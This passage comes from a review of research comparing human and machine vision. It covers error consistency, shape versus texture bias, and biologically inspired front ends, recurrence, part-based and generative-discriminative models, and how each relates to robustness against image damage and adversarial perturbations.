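If a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the pictures. If they agree this way on 80% instead, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Blurring raised CLIP's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, and its shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as the blur got stronger.

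This result weakened the case that human vision works by generating what it expects to see. Some had seen evidence for that idea in Imagen, a program that generates pictures, because it scored 0.31 and had a shape bias of 0.99 when researchers adapted it to label images. But Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and CLIP did even better than Imagen when its input was shrunk in the same way. Wolff and colleagues note that human vision passes on little fine detail when an image is shown for 200 milliseconds. Part of the measured difference between people and networks may therefore come from giving the network detail that people didn't have time to use.

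### A model retina and early cortex

Other researchers copy the first stages of the visual system and let the rest of the network learn. VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the start of a convolutional network with a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The settings of the model's edge filters come from recordings of monkey neurons and stay fixed during training. This replacement made networks more resistant to both image changes computed to mislead them and ordinary image damage.

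The choice of filters matters, but coarser filters are not always better. A survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), reports that removing VOneNet's finest filters made networks more resistant to blur but less resistant to computed changes. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), a front end with evenly spread filter settings was about 9% less accurate, in relative terms, on damaged pictures than one whose settings followed those of real neurons. So the benefit comes partly from the biological details, not just from having fixed edge filters.

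In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added a model of the retina before the V1 stage to adjust for local brightness and contrast. On small photographs with 75 kinds of damage, a ResNet-18 with both stages was about 18% more accurate than the plain version in relative terms, as if accuracy had risen from 20% to about 24%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by a few per cent. The V1 stage alone helped ResNet-18 by 10% but VGG-16 by only 3%. The study did not test computed changes.

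Much larger gains appear in Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. The team modelled the light-sensitive cells of the retina as a grid, one per pixel, in which current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages:

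current from cell j to cell i = conductance × (voltage of j − voltage of i)

If a computed change raises one pixel and lowers the next, current between the two cells reduces the difference, so the grid smooths the image before it reaches the network. Under repeated attack, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception networks with this filter kept accuracies of 48%, 68% and 44%. With other preprocessing, such as image compression, accuracy fell to about 10%.

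These figures need caution because the attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the network's error, working backwards through every step, including the filter. Yue and colleagues report that the advantage disappears when they rebuild the filter so that this calculation can pass through it. This suggests that the filter largely kept the attacker from finding harmful changes and did much less to help the network resist them. A retina may still remove some noise in this way, but the experiment is weak evidence that gap junctions explain why people resist such changes.

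### Recurrence and hidden objects

The visual system can also use its initial response to an image to fill in missing parts. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018), Hanlin Tang and colleagues found that people could name many objects with less than 15% of the object visible, but not when a mask immediately followed the picture. Electrodes in patients' brains recorded later responses to partly visible objects than to whole ones. Both findings fit the view that recognizing partly hidden objects requires slower, recurrent processing.

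The team then tested this idea in a network. Standard one-way networks did poorly on the hidden objects, but adding connections among the units of a late layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. These connections let the layer's activity settle over several steps into one of its stored patterns for whole objects. A partial view of a dog might start the activity close to the stored pattern for that dog, and the connections would then move it to that pattern.

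Completion of this kind should help when a change only removes evidence, as a plain white square does. But if a sticker adds strong evidence for "toaster", the activity could just as easily settle into the toaster pattern. Recurrence alone also doesn't give a network humanlike sensitivity to arrangement, as CORnet's results with the half-flipped silhouettes showed. A poster by Ezgi Fide, listed in Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* (2026), reports that tasks requiring recurrence made networks less like the monkey inferior temporal cortex. What recurrent connections learn to do evidently matters more than whether a network has them.

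### Finding the parts first

Theories that people recognize objects by their parts suggest a different addition to a network, a stage that finds an object's parts before the network classifies the object. Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues built such a network in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Its first stage marks which pixels belong to which part, such as a head, a leg or a wheel. A very small second network then classifies the object from this map. The researchers trained the two stages together on photographs in which people had outlined the parts.

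Part-based networks were more accurate than a ResNet-50 on three sets of photographs, and more resistant to changes computed to mislead them. Among networks with the same resistance, the part-based ones were up to 15 percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures. They also relied less on texture and were more robust to ordinary image damage. These results fit the idea that parts stabilise recognition, since a change must alter the map of parts enough to suggest another object.

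However, the comparison does not establish that parts alone caused the difference. The part-based networks learned from outlines as well as labels, and the outlines mark which pixels belong to the object. The networks also used adversarial training, so parts added to its benefit without replacing it. People, by contrast, learn to recognise animals without needing anyone to outline their parts.

### Noise, more data and a different goal

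The most obvious way to make a network tolerate a change is to train it on images with that change. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted photographs. Each version outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, but the improvement barely carried over to other distortions. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise.

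Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Two networks trained on eight kinds of image did well on all eight, but they were right only 11% to 14% of the time on the one kind of noise left out of their training. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. People had never practised on most of these distortions, so their stability must come from something more general than familiarity with each one.

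Training networks on far more ordinary images has brought them closer to human performance than giving them features of human vision has. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) found that the best networks by then matched or beat people on most sets of distorted images. The networks' errors still differed from people's, but were often more similar when training used ten to a thousand times as many images. CLIP was among the networks whose errors were most like people's.

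More recent growth seems to have made networks less like primate vision. *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys. As accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, networks became better at predicting how neurons in the inferior temporal cortex would respond, but beyond that they became worse. The researchers found the same reversal when they compared the parts of a picture that people marked as helping them recognise the object with the areas that most affected each network's answer. The match was best for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and more accurate networks relied increasingly on other areas, such as the background.

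Training can reward a network for using the same image areas that people use. Linsley and colleagues report that this made the network's sensitivity to computed changes more like people's, and its activity more like that of the monkey neurons. Together with the results from the brain-matched networks that Shao's team studied, this suggests that detailed information about human vision can help even when a single summary of it, such as a preferred band of detail, does not.

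Networks might also become more human-like if they learned what pictures normally look like as well as how to label them. A purely discriminative network learns only the probability of each label given the picture. A generative one learns how probable the picture itself is. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained eleven networks of the same design on different mixtures of the two goals, based on the identity

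log p(picture, label) = log p(label | picture) + log p(picture)

A mixture came closest to people on all six comparisons, which ranged from judging how glossy a surface looks to making human-like errors on distorted photographs. The best mixtures had a shape bias of nearly 0.7. The researchers' explanation is that a patch of fur may be enough to predict "cat", but a picture with fur in the wrong places is improbable, so the second goal leads the network to learn overall form.

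Chang Ortega and colleagues held the design and the pictures constant, which avoided the flaw that had made Imagen's results hard to interpret. The case for a mixture of goals is weaker for shape bias than for the other measures, because shape bias kept rising as the generative goal was given more weight, and no meaningful score could be obtained for the fully generative network. None of the six comparisons involved computed image changes.

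### New designs or new training

Networks may rely on texture because of how they are built or because of what they learn. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the cause is the design of convolutional networks. Their filters cover small areas, and later steps discard the exact position of each detected feature. On this view, training on more data or altered images may change a network's answers for a while but leave the cause in place, and networks will need recurrence, explicit representations of parts or built-in geometry to use shape as people do.

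His main experiment used tiny pictures of striped squares and dotted circles, so either shape or pattern was enough to tell the two categories apart. When he swapped the patterns, the networks classified the pictures by pattern rather than shape. Forcing most of a convolutional network's units to stay inactive made it use shape more, even with the same training pictures, but this did not help on patterned digits or clothes.

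The experiment shows a bias toward texture, but it doesn't show that convolution causes that bias. A vision transformer and a simple network without convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Like the cue-conflict test, the experiment measures which cue a network relies on more, not whether it could use the other.

Lu's results are the strongest objection. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on the same photographs, went from a shape bias of 0.34 to 0.90 when only the appearance of those photographs changed during training. Stylised training had already raised it to 0.81. A fixed tendency in the design cannot explain such differences. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) lowered a ResNet-50's texture bias from 55% to 30% without altering the pictures, by adding a branch that penalises the network for extracting local texture. The branch is partly a change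 of design, but it works by changing what training rewards.

Kayyam's argument is stronger if "using shape" means using the arrangement of an object's parts. The stylised ResNet had a high shape bias but failed on the anagram pictures and on the shapes hidden in scenes. Developmental training improved recognition of the hidden shapes but left it far below human performance. Training can clearly make a convolutional network prefer shape, but no one has yet shown that training alone can make it use arrangement as well as people do. The best anagram scores so far come from transformers.

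### Shape bias and resistance to small changes

A higher shape bias does not reliably make a network more stable. Stylised training nearly quadrupled ResNet-50's shape bias but made it slightly worse overall at recognising damaged pictures. Conversely, the adversarially trained network in Lu's comparison withstood changes computed to mislead it well, but had a lower shape bias than any of the developmental networks.

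*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* tested in another way whether shape bias protects a network. It used large computed changes that destroyed the texture of small photographs but left some of the edges. If shape bias were enough, a vision transformer should have used those edges better than a second convolutional network did. Instead, the transformer kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its accuracy on clean pictures than the convolutional network did. The changes had been computed on a convolutional network, which may have favoured the second convolutional network, but the result does not support the idea that shape bias protects a network.

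In the developmental networks, the version with the highest shape bias was usually also the most resistant to damage and to computed changes, and the development of contrast contributed most to both shape bias and resistance. But a common cause would produce the same correlation. Deleting weak waves from the training pictures removes many of the faint patterns that computed changes rely on, which could make the network more resistant, and it also removes texture, which could increase its shape bias.

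Contrast development has the best causal support of the features tried so far for making a network prefer shape, because Lu's team varied it separately, kept the network design and photographs the same, and repeated the full training in many designs. The evidence for adversarial training is much stronger when the goal is to resist low-norm changes larger than a thousandth of the pixel range, although it is an engineering method and nobody supposes that infants learn to see that way. Matching networks to brain scans is the most promising method based on human vision for resisting such changes, since mismatched scans did not bring the same benefit, but researchers do not yet know which property of the brain's responses is responsible. Changes confined to one place, such as a sticker or a ragged stretch of outline, remain mostly untested in these networks; Lu's damaged pictures were blurred,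 noisy or compressed all over.
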